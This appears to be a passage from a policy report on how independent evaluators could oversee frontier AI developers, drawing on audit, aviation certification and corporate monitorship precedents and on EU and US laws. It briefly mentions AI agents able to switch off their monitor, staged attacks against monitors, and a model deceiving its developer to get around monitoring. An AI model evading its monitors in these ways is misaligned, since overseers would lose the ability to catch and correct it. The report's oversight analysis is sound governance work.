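Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors, not managers, now hire the auditor and set its fee. The auditor can't keep the client's books, design its financial software or run its internal audit, though it can still give tax advice if the directors approve. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand over to others after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely.

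A company can still dismiss an auditor it dislikes, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements. The auditor then files a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a 1995 law, if an auditor finds a serious illegal act and managers don't deal with it, the auditor must tell the board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its own report. Companies and auditors seldom make these reports. The Government Accountability Office counted about 30 between 1996 and mid-2003.

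Audits are not very good at uncovering deliberate fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for its 2024 report and found that external auditors were the first to detect 3% of them. Tips exposed 43%, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The study covers only frauds that were caught, and audits may deter others, but the figures suggest that an AI evaluator should put a lot of effort into hearing from staff.

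### Evidence on the independence rules

Research on auditors who sell their clients other services gives mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying their auditors more for other services were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a sign that managers may have adjusted the numbers. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between these fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail. The case for the ban therefore depends more on the obvious conflict of interest than on evidence of harm.

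Rotating audit partners seems to do little for audit quality. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found no evidence that audits get worse the longer a partner stays, and little sign that a new partner improves them. But Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found that companies discovered more past errors after a change of partner, so a new partner may notice what the last one missed.

The evidence for inspecting auditors is better. Some foreign governments used to keep American inspectors out, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare two groups of foreign auditors of US-listed companies: auditors open to inspection and auditors who were not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

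### Inspecting the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, and public companies and broker-dealers fund it through a levy. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), it inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years. Firms cannot influence which audits the inspectors choose.

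The inspectors look for audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. In one case described in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a client used to record some of its revenue. The client's accounts may still have been right, but inspectors often can't tell because they see the auditor's files and have no direct access to the client's managers or books.

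In 2024 inspectors found such deficiencies in an estimated 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate was lower at the Big Four firms, which audit about 80% of the US stock market by value. It rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, about a third of inspected audits were still deficient in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

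These rates don't apply to all audits, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2025, they chose only 12 at random, and all three deficient audits were among those chosen for risk. The 12 clean audits are weak evidence about Deloitte's other audits, because a random 12 would all be clean about 5% of the time even if 22% of its audits were deficient.

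George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the fall from 20% to 8% was random. He notes that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members since the start of Donald Trump's second term, and has cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review it. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, though he admits this is speculation.

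The firms explain the drop differently. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, told Ho and Flook that this was a direct result of investing $1 billion in technology and staff. The PCAOB also warns that results may not be comparable from year to year because inspectors look at different kinds of audit, which makes Kramer's odds less meaningful. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps draft findings and challenges to them secret.

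Other signs suggest that oversight has become milder. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In September 2026 it voted to relax its quality-control standard for audit firms (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026). An inspector of auditors can evidently lose some of its independence too, through its appointments and budget.

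Besides fining firms, the PCAOB can publish its criticisms of their quality controls. It keeps these criticisms secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. In September 2026, it released further parts of two old reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026).

### Boeing's certifiers and the 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer must show the FAA that a new design meets safety rules. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs and tests on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays and manages these employees.

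The FAA has good reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers' engineers. They know the aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA could not easily replace them. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Commercial flying also became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating much of this work.

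In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

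The House transportation committee's 2020 final report described how information failed to reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed playing down MCAS as a new function because it might otherwise require more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees representing the FAA agreed with the plan.

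Boeing also made MCAS more powerful in 2016, after flight tests. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers didn't. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

After the first crash, however, the FAA did have information about the danger. Its own analysis estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after the analysis.

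A 2020 law limited delegation for safety-critical systems, strengthened protection for whistleblowers and required the FAA to approve the company employees who represent the agency. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit but that managers could still retaliate against its members.

### Monitors in criminal settlements

Boeing's later dealings with prosecutors show that companies can negotiate how they are overseen. In 2021 it settled a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and the settlement did not require a monitor. In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken that agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty and have a monitor for three years. A judge rejected the deal, partly because of how the government would choose the monitor. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead. The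 judge dismissed the case that November, though he wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

In a typical monitorship, the company nominates several candidates and prosecutors choose one. The monitor interviews staff, reads documents and recommends changes, usually for two or three years. The company pays the monitor but can't dismiss them on its own. Under Justice Department guidance from 2008, prosecutors should learn of any recommendation the company rejects and consider the rejection when they decide whether the company has kept the agreement. The guidance also bars the company from hiring the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship ends.

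The monitor's influence comes from the charges prosecutors have suspended. The company has usually admitted the facts, so it would have little chance at trial. In 2023 the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson pleaded guilty and paid $206 million after failing to give prosecutors information that its 2019 settlement required. It also had to keep its monitor for another year.

Prosecutors sometimes tolerate slow progress, though. The bank HSBC accepted five years of monitoring after a 2012 money-laundering case. In 2015 prosecutors told the court that the monitor considered the bank's progress too slow, but they dropped the charges on schedule in 2017. A judge ordered the release of a redacted version of one of the monitor's reports, but an appeals court overturned the order, so the public could not judge whether HSBC had changed enough.

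This secrecy is one reason nobody knows how well monitorships work. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether these settlements helped reduce corporate crime. As with bank supervision, simply comparing companies with and without monitors would mislead, because prosecutors impose monitors on companies with worse controls. Companies complain about the cost, and in 2025 the department told prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly and cap their fees.

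### What could transfer to AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with standards that the government would approve. There are so few AI evaluators that the body could review nearly every assessment. But it would need the evaluators' working papers, and METR, Apollo Research and Transluce work on the developers' devices. American audit firms must keep their working papers for seven years. An AI developer could agree to keep evaluators' notes and test records for as long, and let the oversight body read them at the developer's offices.

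The inspector would also need protection from pressures like those on the PCAOB. Funding it through a developer levy that politicians could not easily cut would help. The inspector could publish how many draft findings it had dropped after an evaluator objected, and who decided to drop them. If the PCAOB had published this, the public would know whether Kramer was right.

It would be easy to copy the rule that bars American auditors from having significant business ties with a client, which would probably disqualify Accenture from assessing Anthropic. A ban on evaluators judging their own work would also matter. Goodfire, for example, helps OpenAI debug its training runs, so it should not later assess whether that debugging worked. The ban should still let evaluators help with repairs. An evaluator can explain a flaw in a monitor and later test the patch, as long as the developer's staff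 write it.

A fixed term protects a monitor because prosecutors enforce it. An AI evaluator is protected only by a contract, so a rule like the one for dismissed auditors would help. A developer that ended an evaluator's access or narrowed its assignment would have to disclose the change within four days, and the evaluator could publish a reply. The disclosure would reveal no technical secrets, and a developer could adopt the rule voluntarily.

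The one-day rule for illegal acts could also work for dangers inside an AI company. The company would get the first chance to notify an authority, but it could not keep the evaluator's warning to itself. The authority would then need leverage over the company. Prosecutors can revive charges against a monitored company, but an AI developer usually has no charges to revive. A court settlement after a serious incident could create that leverage and place a monitor inside the developer.

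Delegated certification is the least attractive model. AI developers' own safety staff already face much the same conflict as Boeing's certifiers, and they have no regulator to support them. If a government relied on such staff because it lacked its own experts, it should at least choose them, protect their jobs and let them report to it directly. The 2016 change to MCAS also suggests that if a developer gives its agents new permissions after an assessment, it should tell the assessor, whoever that is, before the agents use them.

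### Judging safety without agreed standards

Auditors and certifiers work from shared standards. Under FAA guidance, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Boeing gave an MCAS malfunction a lower severity rating because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Investigators could later identify that assumption as wrong. No comparable figure exists for misconduct by AI agents, and researchers disagree about how to measure it.

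This limits what an inspector of AI evaluators could do. In the earlier example, a developer's monitor caught 46 of 50 staged attacks. If an evaluator called this adequate, the inspector could check the count of 46 against the records, and confirm that the evaluator chose the attacks itself and disclosed any tests it dropped. But the inspector could not say whether 92% is enough, so it could punish an evaluator for carelessness or dishonesty but hardly for being too lenient.

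It also means that AI evaluators can't yet give the equivalent of a clean audit opinion. If one evaluator required a monitor to catch 90% of attacks and another required 99%, a developer could hire the first and announce that its agents were safe. Customers would probably read too much into "safe". Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem in accounting, where many people believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, although auditors promise only "reasonable assurance".

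If governments chose a number, developers might train their monitors just to pass the official test. Brundage and colleagues warn of similar box-ticking in financial audits, and want to combine standard evidence requirements with professional judgment.

Evaluators can already check whether a developer followed its own stated procedures, much as a monitor checks whether a company has complied with its settlement. The closest equivalent in accounting is the auditor's separate opinion on a company's internal controls. But Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* reports that in May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting about 80% of public companies from having to obtain this opinion, to save them money.

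## What laws and government agreements require

No law in force in December 2026 gives METR or any other private evaluator its own right to examine an AI developer. The European Union can demand access for its officials and for experts it appoints, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor. Elsewhere in the United States, evaluators see what developers agree to show them.

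| Instrument | What an outsider may see | Independence from the developer | Power over a decision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and the model, including its source code | The European Commission chooses the experts | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | The model, for testing | The developer chooses an independent evaluator | None | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
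| Illinois SB 315 | What the auditor needs to check compliance | No financial interest in the developer | None for the auditor; the state can seek fines | Enacted; audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | What the developer agrees to share | State certification | None | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing by itself | Standards for registered auditors | None | Signed on 9 September 2026; California laws normally take effect the next 1 January |
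| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Federal licence for those who judge safety | Evaluators must report imminent catastrophic risk; the government can suspend a model | Bill in a House committee |
| White House accord | What the company agrees to share | The company hires the auditor | None | Signed on 29 September 2026; auditors due by 31 December |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of new models have had to assess and reduce these risks since 2 August 2025, and those with older models have until August 2027.

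Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents and information from developers. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model through an API or deeper technical means if that information doesn't show whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. Apollo Research, for example, could then examine a model with legal authority, but the Commission would decide which questions it investigated.

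Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are less suited to decisions about internal use. Article 92 provides access to a model but not to staff meetings. According to the Act's introductory recitals, a model doesn't count as on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exempts an unreleased coding agent.

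The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In Appendix 3.5, signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the external tests if the model is at least about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. If they couldn't find one, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

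This commitment is firmer than those in the companies' own frameworks, but it covers only tests of the model. The evaluator has no say in what the developer does with the results.

### Illinois and California

Illinois, California and New York all require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to DLA Piper (2026). Only Illinois also requires an outside audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law, SB 315, requires one every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

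The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so auditors can't sue under it if a developer denies them access.

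The law may also help evaluators hear from staff. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and give directors and officers a quarterly summary. An engineer who is afraid to be seen talking to an auditor could use the channel instead.

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state to certify "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The laws could help a hospital tell a serious evaluator from a careless one, but they don't require developers to hire any of these evaluators or let them into their offices.

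### Full compliance with a weak framework

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer kept its promises but doesn't assess whether they were good enough. The table shows how an auditor and a safety evaluator might judge the same imaginary company.

| Rule in the company's framework | What the company did | Auditor of compliance | Evaluator of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor must cover at least half of agents' sessions | It covered 60% | Complied | The other 40% included all the agents that can release new code |
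| Staff must test a model's hacking ability before public release | They tested it the day before | Complied | Engineers had already been using it internally for two months |
| An executive must approve the risk report | The head of products approved it | Complied | The head of products would have lost a bonus if the launch had slipped |

The company would pass its audit without a single deviation, although its most powerful agents had no monitor.

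An Illinois auditor could object if a framework left out a required subject. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists several, including cybersecurity and the risks of internal use. But this company's framework does have a rule on monitoring internal agents, although the rule is too weak. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move towards making companies show that their processes work as intended, and this company's processes did work as intended.

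Compliance audits are still useful because they catch broken promises. They are also fairer to developers, who know in advance what the auditor will check. But if a company can be fined for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less. Illinois partly guards against this by requiring developers to publish any material change to a framework within 30 days and justify it, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The public could then see that a company had lowered its standard.

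### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Section 4 would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. Section 5 would require the largest developers to retain a federally licensed evaluator to judge whether their framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. This requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

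The licensed evaluator could see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff, and would examine internal use as well as public releases. At least every six months, it would have to send its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften them before officials saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to say in writing what it would do, and the evaluator would have another seven days to say whether that was enough.

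If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

In the earlier example, an evaluator found on a Monday that agents due for launch on Friday could switch off their monitor. Under the bill, the secretary could learn of this by Thursday, but only if the evaluator considered the flaw an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The evaluator could still report a less serious flaw, but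 the launch could go ahead during the 14 days the developer has to reply.

The bill's definition of adequate safety is also questionable. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In a hypothetical case, a model with $500 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is only $100 billion. It would pass even if a cheap extra safeguard could remove most of the danger.

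The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. It was still in committee in the latest records, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on frontier developers, and its sponsors named the Illinois law as a target. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a proposal that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

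Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, in mid-2027, the first licensed assessments might not begin until about 2029. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable evaluator got its licence.

### The White House accord

The one-page accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee.

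The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by the same date, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor that might be expected to apply them.

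Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and could gain business from recognised standards, but her question is fair because a company could keep its promise under the accord by hiring a lenient auditor.

### Compulsion, licences or consent

People who want outside evaluation disagree about who should do it and whether developers should be able to refuse.

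The case for letting governments compel access is that a company can't refuse it or end it when a finding becomes inconvenient, and the officials who learn of a danger can also act on it. The EU has taken this approach. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block deployment, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed requiring government tests before a model goes on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

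The main objection is that officials may lack the skill to use this power well, or may use it for political ends. The FRONTIER Act would limit abuse by making the secretary justify an order at a hearing and letting the developer appeal to a federal court. Lack of skill is harder to fix, and a badly drafted law can miss the event that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to others; the break-in began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

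Licensed private evaluators could combine specialist skills with a legal right of access. The government would need to assess only the evaluators, not every model, and could withdraw the licences of those that did poor work. Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that aiming such duties at a few very large companies would spare smaller ones needless paperwork.

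The FRONTIER Act would still let developers pick their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did when their auditors invented readings. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, but perhaps only after a disaster. The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over such a disaster. Letting the Commerce Department assign evaluators from the licensed list would be safer.

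Voluntary agreements have the great advantage of already existing. METR was working inside Anthropic more than a year before the first Illinois audit is due. METR's terms are also better in some ways than the Illinois rules, since METR publishes its own findings, whereas a developer covered by the Illinois rules will redact its auditor's report before publishing it. A company and an evaluator can also change an agreement in weeks if it isn't working.

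But a developer can refuse a voluntary agreement, narrow it or let it expire, and it has the most reason to do so when an evaluator is close to finding a problem that would cost it money. Voluntary access is therefore a poor substitute for a law, though it is a good way to learn what a law should require. A law could also do harm if it set a low standard, because a developer might cite its yearly compliance audit as a reason to end METR's access. Legislators could prevent some of this by stating that the audit is a minimum.

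### What an evaluator could do today

If an American developer refused an evaluator's request in December 2026, the evaluator's options would depend on its contract. If the contract promised the access, the evaluator could sue, but American courts usually award money for a broken contract, and an evaluator loses little money by not seeing a log. It could also use any route the contract provides, such as Transluce's right to go to OpenAI's board committee, and disclose the refusal publicly if the contract allows it. Without a contract, it could only complain publicly.

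If a developer ignored an evaluator's finding, the evaluator would have more options if the developer had also broken the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so a broken promise can be a violation, which the state's attorney general can punish. The law also provides for members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

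Confidentiality would be the main difficulty. Federal trade secrets law protects a person who reveals a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't expressly cancel a confidentiality agreement. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies to use such agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. The rule could matter if a company preparing to sell shares had misled investors about its safeguards. California's protections for AI whistleblowers cover developers' employees, so an evaluator's staff probably can't rely on them.

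In Europe, an evaluator could take its evidence to the Commission's AI Office, which could open its own evaluation. EU law also protects contractors' staff who report breaches of the AI Act through the proper channels.

Nearly all the American reporting routes require a broken law or promise, and an evaluator at the company with the weak framework would have neither to report. It could tell the directors that the most powerful agents had no monitor, and tell the public whatever its contract allowed. If the company also sold the model in Europe, the evaluator could alert the European Commission, which can act on a systemic risk even when a company has kept every promise in its framework.
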